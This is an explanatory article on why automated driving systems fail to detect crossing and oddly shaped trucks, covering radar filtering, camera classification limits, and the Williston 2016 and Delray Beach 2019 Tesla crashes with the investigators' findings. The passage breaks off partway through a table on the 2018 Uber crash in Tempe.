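# Why automated cars fail to detect crossing and unusually shaped vehicles, and whether retraining stops repeats

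## How a car detects other vehicles and why some are hard to detect

Driving automation is software that steers a car and controls its speed, using cameras and other sensors to locate the road and the traffic on it. With a Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, a human driver must watch the road the whole time and take over when something goes wrong. A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. Many cars also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent.

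Each system has an operational design domain, the roads and conditions its maker designed it for, but drivers can sometimes use it outside that domain. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives an example in its report on a 2019 crash, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). Tesla's manual described Autopilot as a system for limited-access highways with no cross traffic, but the software let drivers turn it on wherever it detected adequate lane markings.

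Cars with this equipment have driven into large vehicles that an attentive person would have noticed. Some of those vehicles were crossing traffic, meaning they were moving across the car's path at roughly a right angle, and others were trucks lying on their sides. Near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a car on Autopilot passed under a crossing semitrailer, and the car's driver died.

### From sensor signal to brakes

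The NTSB's 2017 report on the Williston crash described an automated control system as sensors, computers that process the sensor data, and actuators that work the brakes and steering. Most of the trouble with unusual vehicles arises when the computers process the data.

When a truck with a semitrailer pulls out of a side road 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the car's camera and radar pick up signals from it many times a second. Perception software turns those signals into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. It must mark off a region of the image or a cluster of radar reflections as one object (detection) and label that object as a truck, car or pedestrian (classification). Tracking links the detections of one object over time, and the change in position between them gives the truck's speed and direction. If the car has several types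 of sensor, sensor fusion combines their data into one estimate, in some designs by requiring two sensors to agree. Prediction software then extrapolates the truck's path over the next few seconds. Planning software compares that path with the car's own and commands braking if the two meet.

The car would reach the truck in five seconds. A truck and trailer 21 metres long, crossing at 5 metres per second, needs about that long to clear a single lane. If the car brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in 75 metres. That leaves 2.5 seconds to complete all the steps before braking.

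A research project for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, tested AEB systems on crossing targets. The project's 2011 report, which NHTSA (2017) quotes, found that the systems usually recognised the target very late or never because it was in view so briefly.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records brightness and colour but not distance, so software has to use an object's apparent size, its position on the road and other cues in the picture to infer how far away it is.

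Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to the nearest surface along each ray. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses scans of 128 beams by 1,300 horizontal directions, or about 166,000 distances per scan. The side of a trailer returns many of these measurements whether or not the software has a class for trailers.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and direction of whatever reflects them. It also measures speed directly, from the change in the waves' frequency (the Doppler shift), but only the part of the speed that points towards or away from the sensor (the radial speed). *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer radars that also resolve height, and rates them better than lidar on range and in bad weather, but worse on the number of points and the completeness of surfaces. Radar software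 also usually drops reflections below a set strength early on, which can remove weak reflections from real objects before any later step can use them.

### Why radar software discards stationary objects

From a moving car, everything stationary ahead appears to approach. *RaMOD* (2026), a paper on detecting moving objects by radar, gives a stationary object's radial velocity as −v cos θ, where v is the car's forward speed and θ is the object's angle from straight ahead. At 30 metres per second, a sign gantry straight ahead approaches at 30 metres per second and a lamp post 60 degrees to the side approaches at 15. Software can check each reflection against this formula. Texas Instruments (2024), in a design guide for its radar chips, notes that reflections that match it are easy to filter out.

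Designers filter out stationary radar returns because the road surface, guard rails, signs and bridges all produce them, and radar often gives too little information to distinguish a bridge the car can drive under from an obstacle it cannot. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites test data from the company comma.ai in which overhead structures triggered two of ten automatic emergency braking activations. The driverless racing car described in *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022) used software that sorted radar objects by their absolute speed, because the sensor produced many false positives and the team wanted only the moving objects. A consequence of such filtering appears in Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, a page for owners of 2022 Ram trucks, which warns that the adaptive cruise control will not react to a stopped vehicle that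 comes into view when the car in front changes lanes.

The same filter can remove a crossing trailer, even though the trailer is moving. Suppose the trailer in the example crosses at 5 metres per second. The part straight ahead of the car moves exactly sideways, so its radial speed is 30 metres per second, the same as the gantry's. Two degrees to the side, the trailer's radial speed differs from a stationary object's by only 0.17 metres per second. *SAFERad* (2025) puts the speed resolution of most automotive radars at around 0.25 metres per second, which is too coarse to show the difference. At a distance of 60 metres, the zone within two degrees of straight ahead is about four metres across, slightly wider than the car's lane, so all of the trailer that blocks the lane looks stationary by speed alone.

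The difference grows at wider angles, reaching 0.87 metres per second at 10 degrees, which a radar could in principle resolve. But the filter needs some tolerance, and *RadarTrack* (2025) explains that larger errors in measured speed and angle require a looser test of what counts as stationary.

Software generally has to track an object over time or use another sensor to recover its sideways speed, as Wu and colleagues and *Tangential Velocity Estimation Using Near-Field Automotive Radar Model* (2025) both point out. A neural network can also estimate it. In *RadarOSV*, Fang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) combined two radars and trained a network to estimate the part of an object's motion that the Doppler shift does not show.

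Not every car discards stationary objects outright. NHTSA noted that Tesla's 2016 system was also meant to detect them in the car's path while cruise control was on. But *Savvy* (2024) reports that Tesla attributed the Williston crash partly to the radar filtering out the trailer as an overhead road sign.

### Fixed classes and the side of a trailer

The camera can also miss the same trailer, but for a different reason. A typical camera detector is a neural network trained on labelled pictures. It draws a box around each object that it assigns to one of a fixed list of classes. If the training pictures lack a certain shape or viewing angle, the network may give a low score to an object with that shape or seen from that angle, and the software will drop it.

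The camera chip in 2016 Teslas, Mobileye's EyeQ3, relied on a large set of pictures of vehicles from behind. NHTSA concluded that the side of a trailer would not be a "true" target in that dataset, and that complex or unusual shapes could delay or prevent classification. Trucks are also hard to detect because, as *CVR-LSE* (2022) notes, their shapes and sizes vary so much. In an extreme case reported by Cheng and colleagues, a detector found 1.0% of tree-hauling trucks until they added synthetic examples to its training data.

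A trailer seen from the side also has few features to recognise. The one that the NTSB measured after the 2019 crash was a 53-foot (16-metre) box with two axles, so its side was mostly one plain surface with few wheels in view. Its lower edge stood 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) above the road, and a camera can record the lane continuing on the far side through a gap that high. A trailer may also be too long to fit in the image. In an image crop that covers 15 degrees, a 16-metre trailer fills the full width at about 61 metres, and neither end is visible at closer range. *DID-M3D* (2022), a paper on single-camera detection, lists objects cut off by the image edge among its failure cases, because they give few clues to their location and orientation.

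*SeaBird* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worse camera detectors do on large objects than on cars. It used average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. On the KITTI-360 dataset, six single-camera detectors scored between 22.5% and 45.1% on cars and below 1% on large objects. The test was strict because a detection counted only if the predicted 3D box and the true box shared at least half of the total volume they covered together. A detector that found a large object but placed it too far away could therefore get no credit. On nuScenes, a dataset recorded by cars with six cameras, the gap was smaller but still wide, with one strong detector scoring 68.7% on cars and 37.1% on trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles.

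A shortage of pictures cannot fully explain why large objects are hard to detect, since the KITTI-360 dataset has about one large object for every two cars. Kumar and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how detectors learn distance. Training usually penalises the error in the estimated distance, so random error disturbs the learning just as much for a trailer as for a car. They instead tried the "dice loss", a penalty based on how much the predicted and true footprints overlap when seen from above. In their simplified model, the penalty for an error η on an object of length ℓ is |η|/ℓ, up to a maximum of 1. When errors are small, the variance of the training signal is about 1/ℓ², or 1/16 for a 4-metre car and 1/144 for a 12-metre trailer. With the usual absolute-error penalty, the variance is 1 at any length.

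In the model, distance is the only source of error, which is an optimistic assumption. In practice, the new penalty raised the best detector tested from 7.6% to 13.2% on large objects, compared with its score of 42.5% on cars. The training method therefore matters, but most of the gap between large objects and cars remained.

### Occupancy estimation

Another approach, occupancy estimation, detects objects without having to identify them. It divides the space around the car into small cubes, or voxels, and estimates whether each one is filled. Fang and colleagues use cubes 20 centimetres wide and classify each as free space, ground or object. An overturned truck then shows up as a mass of filled cubes across the road, even if the software has no class for a truck on its side. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) lists overturned vehicles among the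 hazards that do not fit conventional detectors' predefined classes.

The grid also keeps more of an object's shape than a box does, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out. This extra detail can be a drawback with a trailer. A box drawn around the trailer covers the gap underneath, but an accurate grid leaves the gap empty, so the planning software must check whether the car is too tall to fit through.

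Some evidence suggests that detecting obstacles regardless of their class helps. *CVR-LSE* describes a driverless vehicle in a park that used this method, and reports that it could detect objects it had never encountered before, including a "bizarre truck". But the paper gives only a few illustrative cases and no measured detection rate.

Occupancy software usually depends on a trained network too, so it can mark a cube as empty when something is there. Many versions also give each filled cube a class from a fixed list. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) warns that mainstream methods tend to force unfamiliar objects into known categories. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that labelled a piece of clothing as a bicyclist. For braking, a filled cube with the wrong label is much better than an empty one, but the label matters more when the software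 has to forecast where the object will go.

### Missed obstacles and false braking

A car that braked for every possible obstacle would brake mostly for harmless objects, because they vastly outnumber real obstacles. The following figures are invented to illustrate the choice of when to brake. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 1,000 real obstacles and 10 million harmless things that resemble one, such as bridges, signs and shadows.

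| Rule for braking | Real obstacles detected | False alarms | Obstacles missed | False brakings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, low threshold | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| One sensor, high threshold | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Two sensors, low threshold, both must agree | 98% | 1 in 100 million | 20 | About 0 |

With the low threshold, the car brakes unnecessarily about as often as it brakes for a real obstacle, even though the sensor correctly ignores 99.99% of harmless objects. A higher threshold prevents 900 false brakings but causes the car to miss 40 more obstacles. Requiring sensors to agree before the car brakes seems to be a better tradeoff. According to NHTSA, Tesla's AEB worked that way in 2016.

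Requiring the camera and radar to agree relies on them making independent mistakes, but a side-on trailer is hard for both to detect. If the camera detected half of such trailers and the radar detected one in five, both would detect only one in ten, even if their errors were independent. The 2011 project for NHTSA gave the risk of false activations as one reason not to expect AEB for crossing traffic soon.

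False braking is also a problem for drivers. NHTSA (2026) investigated it in about 695,000 Teslas from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road and nothing ahead in the lane. This happened under cruise control or Autopilot and was separate from AEB. Some of the data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar and camera data to using cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026. Reducing false braking can also make a car slower to brake for real obstacles, but NHTSA's summary gives no figures on whether the updates did so.

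### Detection, prediction and response failures

Even when a car does everything up to this point correctly, it can still hit the truck.

In a detection failure, the system never registers the vehicle as an object or obstacle, or registers it only intermittently. Most of the difficulties above lead to such failures, which still occur in current systems. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) stepped up an investigation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, performs in poor visibility. In the additional crashes the agency reviewed, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

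In a prediction failure, the system detects the vehicle but forecasts its motion wrongly. For example, a pickup being towed backwards is easy enough to detect, but software that assumes vehicles travel in the direction they face will forecast the wrong path for it.

In a response failure, the system registers the vehicle but applies the wrong driving rule to it. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports a similar failure in simulation, with an obstacle at a construction site instead of a vehicle. When the researchers removed the traffic cones around the obstacle, the driving model did not react to it. When they put the cones back and moved the obstacle into the next lane, the model swerved as if the obstacle were still in its own lane. It had apparently learned to associate the manoeuvre with the scene, without checking where the obstacle was. More pictures of that obstacle would not necessarily have helped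 a detector or this model. The researchers suggest training on a wider range of obstacles.

A detection failure can look like a prediction failure. If the detector registers a trailer in one frame and loses it in the next, the tracking software cannot estimate the trailer's sideways speed, and the prediction software has no crossing motion to extrapolate. To tell the two failures apart, investigators need the car's internal data and often the manufacturer's help in reading it. In investigating the 2019 crash, the NTSB relied on Tesla to explain what the camera software had and had not registered.

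## Williston, 2016: a car on Autopilot hits a crossing semitrailer

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, in a 2015 Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. A truck coming the other way turned left across the highway, and the car went under its semitrailer at 74 mph, killing Brown, who was 40. Two federal agencies investigated. Four months after the crash, Tesla announced a software update that its chief executive, Elon Musk, said would very likely have saved Brown's life.

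### The crash

The highway has two lanes in each direction and a median about 60 feet (18 metres) wide. It looks much like a freeway, but side roads and driveways open onto it, so vehicles can legally cross. The truck was turning onto one of those side roads, and the Florida Highway Patrol later cited its driver for failing to yield.

Both drivers had time to react. The road crests 1,132 feet (345 metres) before the intersection, and the NTSB calculated that the drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. NHTSA estimated at least seven seconds in a separate reconstruction. The weather was clear and the road dry.

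More than half of the 72-foot (22-metre) tractor-trailer had already passed through the car's lane when the car struck it, about 45 feet (14 metres) behind its front. A lamp under the trailer's side rail scraped the back of the car's hood, and the trailer then sheared off the roof. Passing underneath slowed the car so little that its airbags did not deploy until it hit a utility pole 8.4 seconds later.

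Brown's last recorded action was to raise the cruise control to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. The cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but it detected none in the final 1 minute 35 seconds. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake, although both functions were on. The NTSB found no record that the car's software had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object, so the evidence points to a detection failure.

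Brown does not seem to have been watching the road. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and it sensed his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

### Three explanations for the missing braking

The crash became public on 30 June 2016. In a post that WRAL TechWire reprinted in full, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky, and that the trailer's height and position had caused the car to pass underneath. Musk gave a different reason on Twitter the same day. The Peak's *Fatal Tesla Autopilot Crash in US* quotes him as saying that the radar ignores whatever looks like an overhead road sign to avoid false braking.

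Mobileye, which supplied the camera chip, said that automatic emergency braking (AEB) was then designed for rear-end collisions and that its systems did not yet respond to vehicles crossing from the side. It planned to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path in 2018. Tesla replied that since January 2016 Autopilot had also braked for anything that interrupted the road surface ahead, provided the radar signal matched. Both statements appear in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*.

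The two companies' explanations are more compatible than they seem, because the car had two ways of deciding to brake. It could brake for something the camera recognised as a vehicle. Mobileye's explanation covers this case, since the chip had learned to recognise vehicles mainly from behind. The car could also brake for an obstacle that the camera detected but could not classify, as long as the radar detected it too. A trailer blocking the road ought to count as such an obstacle, so Mobileye's explanation is incomplete. Tesla's and Musk's explanations cover this second case. If the camera could not distinguish the trailer from the sky, or the radar filtered it out as a sign, the two sensors would not both register an obstacle and the car would not brake.

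The recorded data confirm that the car did not register the truck, but they do not show why. Tesla gave the NTSB 53 variables, including speed, the state of each automated system and the distance to any vehicle ahead. Such data mostly describe what the software concluded, and the NTSB's report contains no raw radar reflections from the approach. The camera images that investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event. Without an image of the trailer from the car's camera, nobody outside Tesla could check whether the trailer blended into the sky.

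Sun glare is an unlikely cause. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness driving behind the truck said glare was not a problem. A sunlit white panel could still have been about as bright as the sky around it, so Tesla's account remains possible.

The evidence for Musk's explanation is also indirect. His explanation fits the physics, because the part of a crossing trailer that lies straight ahead approaches at the same radial speed as a sign. NHTSA also noted that the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. But Tesla said only that the trailer's radar signature "would have looked" similar to a sign's, which reads more like an inference than a measurement. Tesla was still undecided in July, when, according to Reuters, it told US Senate staff that either the camera and radar had both failed to detect the trailer, or the radar had detected it and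 the software had discounted it.

*Fatal Tesla Crash Suggests Autopilot 'Blind Spot'* (Morris, 2016) reported another theory, suggested by Jason Torchinsky of the car website Jalopnik. He thought the radar might be mounted too low in the car's nose to detect objects above the hood. A Model S with nobody inside had recently crept forward into the overhanging end of a trailer in Utah. A blind spot explains that crash better than the one at Williston. A low radar may well miss a trailer a metre away, but at 60 metres a beam that reaches only two degrees above horizontal has risen two metres, well above the trailer's lower edge.

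Tesla and Mobileye also had reasons to protect themselves, since they were ending their partnership. In September, Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, accused Tesla of "pushing the envelope on safety" (Tromans, 2016). Tesla told Fortune (2016) that Shashua's statements were inaccurate and that Mobileye had dropped Tesla for refusing to stop developing its own camera software. However, NHTSA tested Mobileye's main claim, so it does not rest on the company's word alone.

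### Why NHTSA found no defect

NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 28 June 2016 and closed it on 19 January 2017. It covered 43,781 Model S and Model X cars. NHTSA identified no defect in the design or performance of AEB or Autopilot, and no incident in which either had failed to perform as designed.

That conclusion depends on what carmakers had designed the systems to do. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers, and none had designed its AEB to brake for crossing vehicles in any model up to 2016. In the agency's track tests, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most of the rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed its path or turned left in front of it. Failure to brake for crossing vehicles was therefore a known limit of the industry's technology, and NHTSA judged Tesla's AEB to be in line with the state of the art.

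By this standard, a car that drives into the side of a truck is not defective for doing so if its maker didn't design it to avoid that kind of crash. This reasoning is easier to accept for AEB, which backs up a human driver, than for Autopilot, which steers and holds its speed for minutes at a time and so makes it easier for the driver to stop watching the road.

NHTSA considered driver misuse, which can amount to a defect under US law if it is foreseeable. The agency called a distraction of seven seconds or more "uncommon, but foreseeable". It ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had planned for, and concluded that the company's safeguards dealt with any unreasonable risk. Years later, in another investigation, NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient in certain circumstances.

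The 2017 report also found that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. This figure cannot isolate the effect of Autopilot, because it covers all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had driven any miles before installation. It also isn't evidence about how Autopilot handles crossing trucks.

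NHTSA wrote that closing the case was not a finding that the cars had no defect, and it reserved the right to act later. But the decision left any fix up to Tesla, which did not have to recall the cars or update them to detect crossing trailers.

### The September 2016 update

Tesla had already changed the software by then. On 23 September 2016 it sent version 8 to the fleet, which changed how Autopilot supervised drivers and used radar.

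On the crashed car, the first warning to hold the wheel came after one to five minutes of hands-off driving at speeds above 45 mph. According to the NTSB, Version 8 shortened this to three minutes behind another vehicle and two minutes with no vehicle ahead. It also added a lockout that disabled Autosteer after three warnings, for an hour or until the next restart.

The shorter interval would probably not have warned Brown in time. According to NHTSA, Autopilot counted use of the cruise-control stalk as a sign of attention. If Brown's last speed change reset the timer, the two-minute warning would have come about nine seconds after the crash. The lockout might have made more difference. The car had shown Brown seven visual warnings on that trip, and six had progressed to a chime. If each counted towards the limit, he would have lost Autosteer after the third, although he might have held the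 wheel more often if he had known about the rule.

Until 2016, Autopilot's main sensor was the camera, and the radar confirmed what it detected. In *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), Tesla announced that radar would become a primary sensor, able to trigger braking without confirmation from the camera. The new software could read six times as many radar objects from the same hardware. It would also combine snapshots taken every tenth of a second into a three-dimensional picture, because a single snapshot rarely shows whether an object is real or moving.

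Without the camera's confirmation, the cars needed another way to avoid false braking. Tesla wrote that height data from GPS and maps was not accurate enough to determine whether a car would pass under a sign above a rise in the road or a bridge over a dip. The company added that by the time the slope changed, it would be too late to brake.

To limit false braking, Tesla planned to use its fleet to record the locations of harmless objects. At first the cars would not brake on radar alone. Each car would note the position of signs, bridges and other stationary objects, calculate when it would have braked for them, compare that with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add its location to a whitelist of objects to ignore. Once the data indicated that false braking would be rare, the cars would start to brake gently for radar objects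 that were not on the list. Braking force would increase with the system's confidence that a collision would occur, reaching full strength at about 99.99%.

### Whether the radar plan covered crossing trailers

Asked whether the Autopilot update would have saved Brown, Musk answered that nobody could be certain but that Tesla believed so. He reasoned that the car would have detected a large metal object across the road at a place with no known sign, and would therefore have braked, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Believes Autopilot Update Would Have Saved Driver's Life In Fatal Crash*. In a New York Times article archived in News Sniffer's *Elon Musk Says Pending Tesla Updates Could Have Prevented Fatal Crash*, he said only that it "would probably brake". Autocar Professional's *Tesla Autopilot updates to cut accidents by half, says Musk* reported that he also listed a truck crossing the road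 among the things the new software could brake for.

The logic is sound but limited. The old software apparently ignored objects that resembled a sign, as a crossing trailer does. The new software would ignore objects at places where the fleet had already found something harmless. A crossing trailer would not be on that list, so the car would not need to recognize it as a trailer.

But the plan depended on the radar detecting the trailer, one of the points Tesla had not settled in July. Jalopnik's *Why I'm Not Convinced Tesla's Autopilot Update Would Have Prevented That Fatal* raised this doubt the day after Musk spoke, noting that the crashed car's radar did not seem to have detected the trailer either. Better processing can recover a reflection that older software discarded, but only if the radar received it.

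The whitelist could also have led cars to ignore crossing trailers at some intersections. Many intersections have traffic signals hanging over the road, which are the kind of object the fleet would learn to ignore. Tesla's post does not explain how a car would distinguish a trailer from a whitelisted object directly above it. The Williston intersection had no signals, so this problem would not have arisen there.

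Even if the car had braked as soon as the truck entered its path, gentle braking might not have prevented the crash. The truck's speed is unknown because someone moved it the next day and the engine data from the crash became unavailable. If it was crossing at 5 metres per second (11 mph), its front would have entered the car's path about 2.8 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 92 metres away. Braking immediately at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in 91 metres, just short of the trailer. Braking half as hard would have delayed the car by only half a second, but the trailer needed about 1.6 seconds more to clear the lane, so the car would still have hit it at about 52 mph.

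Tesla argued that even when braking did not prevent a collision, the slower impact would rarely cause serious injury. That is reasonable when the front of the car takes the impact, but much less reassuring when a trailer passes over the hood and hits the windshield, as Tesla's June post had described.

Tesla's post describes collecting the locations of harmless objects. It doesn't mention retraining the camera software on pictures of trailers from the side. A whitelist of these locations can reduce false alarms enough to make radar braking tolerable, but the camera would still have been poor at recognising a crossing trailer.

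In September 2017, a year after the update, the NTSB wrote that Level 2 systems still could not reliably identify and respond to crossing traffic. In May 2021, Tesla announced that it was dropping radar from its new cars, over the objections of several of its engineers, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. Electrek (2021) quoted Musk explaining that the cameras had become so good that radar now added more noise than information.

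### The NTSB's verdict and its recommendation on roads

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. The NTSB treated the failure to detect the truck as a limit of the design rather than as part of the probable cause, finding that the system "was not designed to, and did not" identify the crossing truck.

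The NTSB's main recommendation was that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. A maker can, for example, keep a system that cannot detect crossing traffic off roads that have it. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that the carmakers had done so, and called for better ways to sense whether a driver is paying attention, since a hand on the wheel does not show where the driver is looking.

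This remedy works whichever explanation for the missed trailer is correct. Tesla could also have used it, because the car already classified the road it was on using GPS and map data. But the software counted US-27A as a "preferred" road and allowed cruising there at up to 90 mph. A road with a central divider could qualify even if trucks could cross it. Version 8 used the road type only to adjust the timing of warnings.

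Christopher Hart, one of the NTSB's four board members, went further in a concurring statement joined by the chairman, Robert Sumwalt. Hart wrote that few owners read the manual and that the name "Autopilot" might lead the public to think they need not pay attention. He concluded that the software should enforce the limits instead of leaving them to the driver.

Tesla did not add such a restriction in version 8, and in March 2019 a Model 3 on Autopilot hit another crossing semitrailer on a Florida highway.

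## Delray Beach, 2019, and Virginia, 2023: the same kind of crash again

At about 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner was driving to work in Delray Beach, Florida, when his Tesla Model 3 went under a semitrailer that was crossing US Highway 441. Banner, who was 50, died. As at Williston nearly three years earlier, Autopilot was on and neither the driver nor the car braked. In July 2023 a third Tesla driver died in the same way in Virginia.

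Tesla's engineers testified that the company had not changed Autopilot to deal with crossing traffic before the Delray Beach crash, so that crash is not proof that software updates cannot cure this kind of failure. The Virginia crash is harder to interpret. By then Tesla had apparently been training its software on pictures of trucks from the side, and the car did detect something before it hit the truck.

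### Ten seconds on Autopilot

US 441 at Delray Beach has two lanes in each direction and a median, like the highway at Williston, and trucks routinely crossed it near the crash site. The NTSB counted 34 side roads and driveways and 17 places to cross the median in the five miles around the site. The truck in the crash came out of a large farm, where guards estimated that 100 big commercial vehicles passed through the gate every day.

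The truck driver slowed at the stop sign but did not stop. Security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash. The truck then pulled out across the southbound lanes at about 11 mph to turn left. Its driver told investigators that he thought he had plenty of time and that he found it hard to judge the approaching cars' speed in the dark.

Banner set his cruise control to 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit, 12.3 seconds before the impact. He turned on Autosteer 2.4 seconds later, so Autopilot steered for only the last 9.9 seconds. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. It struck the trailer just behind the midpoint, lost its roof and coasted for another 1,680 feet (512 metres).

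Tesla had tightened its warnings after Williston, but at 69 mph the first one was not due until the driver had gone about 25 seconds without a hand on the wheel. Banner reached the truck long before that.

### What the camera and radar registered

This time investigators had video from the car. Tesla gave the NTSB about six seconds of footage from a forward-facing camera, which shows the truck crossing the road ahead.

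The video and the time of day rule out one of the explanations Tesla offered in 2016, a white trailer against a bright sky. The crash happened 27 minutes before sunrise on a stretch of road without street lights. Darkness causes other difficulties, but the trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge, and its amber side lights worked when investigators inspected it later.

The camera software was different too. Tesla had stopped working with Mobileye, which supplied the chip in Joshua Brown's car, and the Model 3 ran Tesla's own vision software on images from eight cameras, three of them facing forward. Since Tesla's system also failed on a trailer seen from the side, Mobileye's reliance on pictures of vehicles from behind can't fully explain this kind of crash.

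Tesla told the NTSB that its vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck as an object or a threat, and that no object detected by the cameras ever matched one in the radar data. As in 2016, AEB needed that match before it would brake, and unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. Tesla also said it had not designed AEB or the forward collision warning to handle crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

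"Not consistently" implies that the software detected the truck some of the time. At Williston, by contrast, the NTSB found no record that the software had identified the truck at all. Delray Beach was still a detection failure, but an intermittent one, which affects every step after detection.

The missing match has at least two possible causes. The radar software may have filtered out the trailer, which was Musk's explanation for Williston. Or both sensors may have detected something, but at positions too far apart for the software to pair them. In The Washington Post's *Inside the final seconds of a deadly Tesla Autopilot crash*, a former Autopilot employee said the orientation of Tesla's cameras could make a semi-truck appear to float 20 feet above the road, like an overpass, in one view and to lie 25 feet below the ground in another. A radar return from the truck's true position would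 match neither. The employee was speaking of trucks in general and did not claim to know what happened in Banner's car.

The need for a match is also hard to reconcile with Tesla's September 2016 announcement that radar would be able to trigger braking without the camera. AEB in Banner's car still depended on both sensors, perhaps because Tesla never extended that plan to AEB in the Model 3 or abandoned it after changing its hardware.

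### How much time the car had to stop

By the NTSB's measurements, the car was travelling at 69 mph, or 30.8 metres per second. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at 0.8 g (7.8 metres per second squared). If the car had braked that hard after a half-second delay for the software to command the brakes and build up pressure, it would have travelled 15 metres during the delay and 61 metres while braking, or 76 metres in total. To stop short of the trailer, it would have had to start reacting about 2.5 seconds before the impact.

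The truck was 68.4 feet (20.8 metres) long, and the car hit it about 13 metres behind its front bumper. At a steady 11 mph (4.9 metres per second), the truck moved 12 metres in the 2.5 seconds before impact. So at the start of those 2.5 seconds, the last moment when the car could still have stopped in time, the truck's bumper was about a metre past the centre of the car's path and had been in the car's lane for roughly half a second.

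Software that reacted only to objects already in its lane would have had that half-second to detect the truck and decide that it was real. Before reaching the car's lane, the truck had to cross a turning lane and a bicycle lane, together 17 feet (5.2 metres) wide, which took about another second. To have a comfortable margin, the software needed to track the truck there and predict its path, so that it could have started braking while the lane ahead was still clear.

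Assuming a steady speed may make the task look slightly harder than it was, because if the truck was still accelerating, it must have entered the lane a little earlier to reach the same point at impact.

The Washington Post's reconstruction gives a later deadline, finding that the car could have avoided the collision by braking 1.6 seconds before impact, when the truck was stretched across both southbound lanes. The deadline is later because the Post used braking distances that Car and Driver had measured for a similar Model 3. Stopping from 69 mph within the distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at that speed requires braking at almost 1 g with no delay. That is a fair estimate of what the brakes and tyres could do, but too optimistic for software that must first detect a truck.

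The trailer's rear needed about another 1.8 seconds to clear the car's path, so slowing down without stopping would not have given it enough time. If the car had braked at 0.8 g when it was 1.5 seconds away, it would still have hit the trailer at about 34 mph. If it had braked with one second left, it would have hit at 48 mph.

A human driver would also have had little time, because the truck entered the roadway only about four seconds before the impact. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to reach the brake pedal would have needed 107 metres to stop from 69 mph, a distance a car covers in about 3.5 seconds at that speed. From the posted 55 mph, the driver would have needed 75 metres. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. That seems right, since a driver can also steer, and can see a truck rolling through a stop sign before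 it reaches the highway.

### How reclassifying an object can erase its motion

To anticipate a crossing, the system must estimate the truck's sideways speed, which requires tracking the truck without interruption. The best public record of what happens when tracking fails comes from a pedestrian crash. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test an automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The human operator at the wheel was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

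The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash reproduces the software's changing classifications of the woman. The SUV was travelling at about 45 mph in the right-hand through lane as she approached from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
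| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

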